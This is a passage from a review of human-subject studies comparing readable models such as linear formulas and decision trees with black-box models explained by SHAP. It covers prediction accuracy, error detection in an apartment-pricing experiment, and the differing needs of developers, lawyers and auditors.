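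Whether people do better with rules or with weights seems to depend on the data. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had 340 people predict the outputs of neural networks that judged wine quality or whether mushrooms were edible, over 27,600 trials. Participants saw the weights of a linear surrogate, a surrogate decision tree, or both. Weights helped most with wine, where the features had roughly linear effects, and the tree helped most with mushrooms, where they did not. People also found the tree harder to use from memory than when it was in front of them, and counterfactual questions harder than forward ones. Participants saw only surrogates, but people would probably have the same difficulties with a tree or linear model that makes the predictions itself.

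### Readable models against explained black boxes

Few studies directly compare readable models with black-box models explained post hoc. In the most useful one, *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) recruited 168 people working in education and 168 in real estate. The education models predicted whether a student would fail, and the housing models predicted whether a house would sell for at least $645,000. Each participant saw one readable model, either a linear regression or a decision tree, and one random forest, with or without SHAP explanations. For each model, they answered one question about what it would predict and another about which feature was most important overall.

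On the first question, Bell and colleagues found no significant difference between readable models and black boxes in either field (p = 0.296 in both). Their test results imply a gap of about 4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7, so the study could have missed a modest difference. Participants rated the readable models as more confusing (p = 0.004 in education, p < 0.001 in housing).

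On the second question, results varied widely between individual models, though the averages hide this. In housing, about 85% of people named the right feature with either linear regression or SHAP, 63% with the forest alone, and fewer than 40% with the decision tree. With the tree, people often picked the feature at the top or at the end of a branch, even though the instructions explained which features were important. Bell and colleagues report no significant difference between the two kinds of model here either, but in housing people clearly did better with the black boxes, mainly because they did so badly with the tree.

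These results are good evidence that seeing a tree or a formula is not enough to understand it. They are weaker evidence that black boxes with explanations are just as easy to understand. Every participant saw how important each feature was to the model overall, so even the forest without SHAP came with a post hoc explanation, and people could read the answer to the second question from it. Participants also answered only one question of each kind per model, which is a coarse test, and spent only about ten minutes on the whole survey. A patient reader could use the tree to work out every prediction it would make, but participants were not asked to do that.

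The study also does not show that people can have more accuracy without losing understanding. For houses, the best black box, XGBoost, had a clear advantage on the measure that mattered most for policy. Of the quarter of houses it scored highest, 85% were above the threshold, compared with 78% for the best readable model. But participants saw a random forest instead of XGBoost, and its result was 78%, the same as the decision tree's.

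### Noticing mistakes

In the asthma example that Lipton describes, reading a model could reveal a dangerous error. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether ordinary users notice errors in this way. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, who estimated apartment prices in New York with the help of a linear regression. Some people saw the model's formula and others saw only its prediction. The model used either two features or eight. With two, the formula was

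price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

Both versions gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all the apartments, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 in each of these four groups and 250 with no model. People who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's output much better than the other groups, by about 0.9 standard deviations according to the reported test statistics. People who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, about 0.6 standard deviations behind the rest. Seeing eight coefficients apparently helped people less than seeing none, although Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this comparison.

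Understanding the short formula did not lead people to use it better. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better to follow it. But people who saw the two-feature formula followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box (p = 0.5).

The test of error detection was an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature formula gives

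3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000,

which is far too high, since a third bathroom adds little to a one-bedroom apartment. People who could see a formula stayed closer to this price than people who could not, by about 0.2 standard deviations. The difference was about 0.3 in a second experiment, which had 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and the formula's disadvantage disappeared. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment was unusual. The formula again made people who saw no warning worse at correcting the model, by a little over a third of a standard deviation, but it made no significant difference for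 those who saw one.

This is strong evidence that a readable model can make users less alert. But it does not favour post hoc explanation, because the black boxes in these experiments had no explanations. A SHAP chart with eight bars would also put more numbers on the screen and might distract people just as much.

People may also trust a model too much because it looks simple. Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman, in *What do we even know about interpretability?*, showed people the same model either as a points score or as a logical rule with alternative sets of conditions. People relied more on the score and made more serious errors with it. When the researchers made the score look more complicated by using fractional coefficients, people behaved much as they did with the rule.

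### Deciding better

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled results from 27 articles on classification tasks. People who saw an AI's prediction with an explanation did better than people with no help (4,589 participants), but only slightly better than people who saw the prediction alone (7,706 participants). Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the prediction. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true benefit of explanations may be even smaller. The type of explanation (feature scores, counterfactuals or similar examples) made no significant difference.

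Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on generative AI. On average, people working with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse (0.18 to 0.52) than whichever of the two did better alone. So people often made poor use of good advice or followed bad advice.

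The gain over people working alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory because the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in many ways. It is also weak evidence about LIME or SHAP. A generative model can write a helpful argument for its answer that is unrelated to how it reached that answer, and the argument may still improve decisions.

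Neither review compares readable models with explained black boxes, so they cannot show which lead to better decisions, but they do show that explanations usually help less than one might hope. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments and suggests that part of the problem is how people use explanations. All three types of explanation helped people detect deceptive text, but people missed most of the possible gain. Compared with having only the AI's prediction, ideal use of the information that explanations can draw out of the text could have raised accuracy by about 10% in one experiment and 15% in the other.

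People also use explanations as a reason to agree. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 participants, who accepted the AI's advice more often when it came with an explanation, even when the advice was wrong. In a task where the AI is usually right, this can raise average accuracy while making its errors harder to catch.

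### Different readers need different things

The participants' background explains some of the disagreement between studies. Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, benefited less from AI than other people (p < 0.001), so experiments on crowdworkers may underestimate what professionals would gain. But people who work in a field are not necessarily good at interpreting models. About a third of the responses in Bell and colleagues' study reported confusion. In education, confused participants were much worse at predicting every model except the forest without SHAP, which came with the least to read. The extra information may have confused them, though people who were already struggling may have been more likely to report confusion.

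The measure of success also depends on the reader's job. Someone judging one apartment needs to know whether to trust the prediction for it, and a warning that the case is unusual may help more than a formula or a SHAP chart. A developer wants to find faults that affect many cases, and has time to look for them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the formula this way when they saw that it put a very high value on extra bathrooms, and so knew which apartments it would price badly. Yet seeing the same formula made their participants less likely to notice the fault.

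Lawyers and auditors have other needs. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) examined experts' views on explanations under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The experts disagreed about SHAP plots. One said they made the model understandable, others found them uninformative or too difficult, and two thought they might mislead people. SHAP might still help customers challenge a decision by showing them where to ask further questions. One expert said customers could contest a decision without understanding the explanation.

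An auditor may instead need to check that a model never uses a forbidden feature, such as a student's sex. The auditor can tell from a short tree or formula whether the model uses that feature directly, but not from a SHAP plot for one student. None of these experiments gave people that task, so the poor results for readable models are not a reason for auditors to give up such models.
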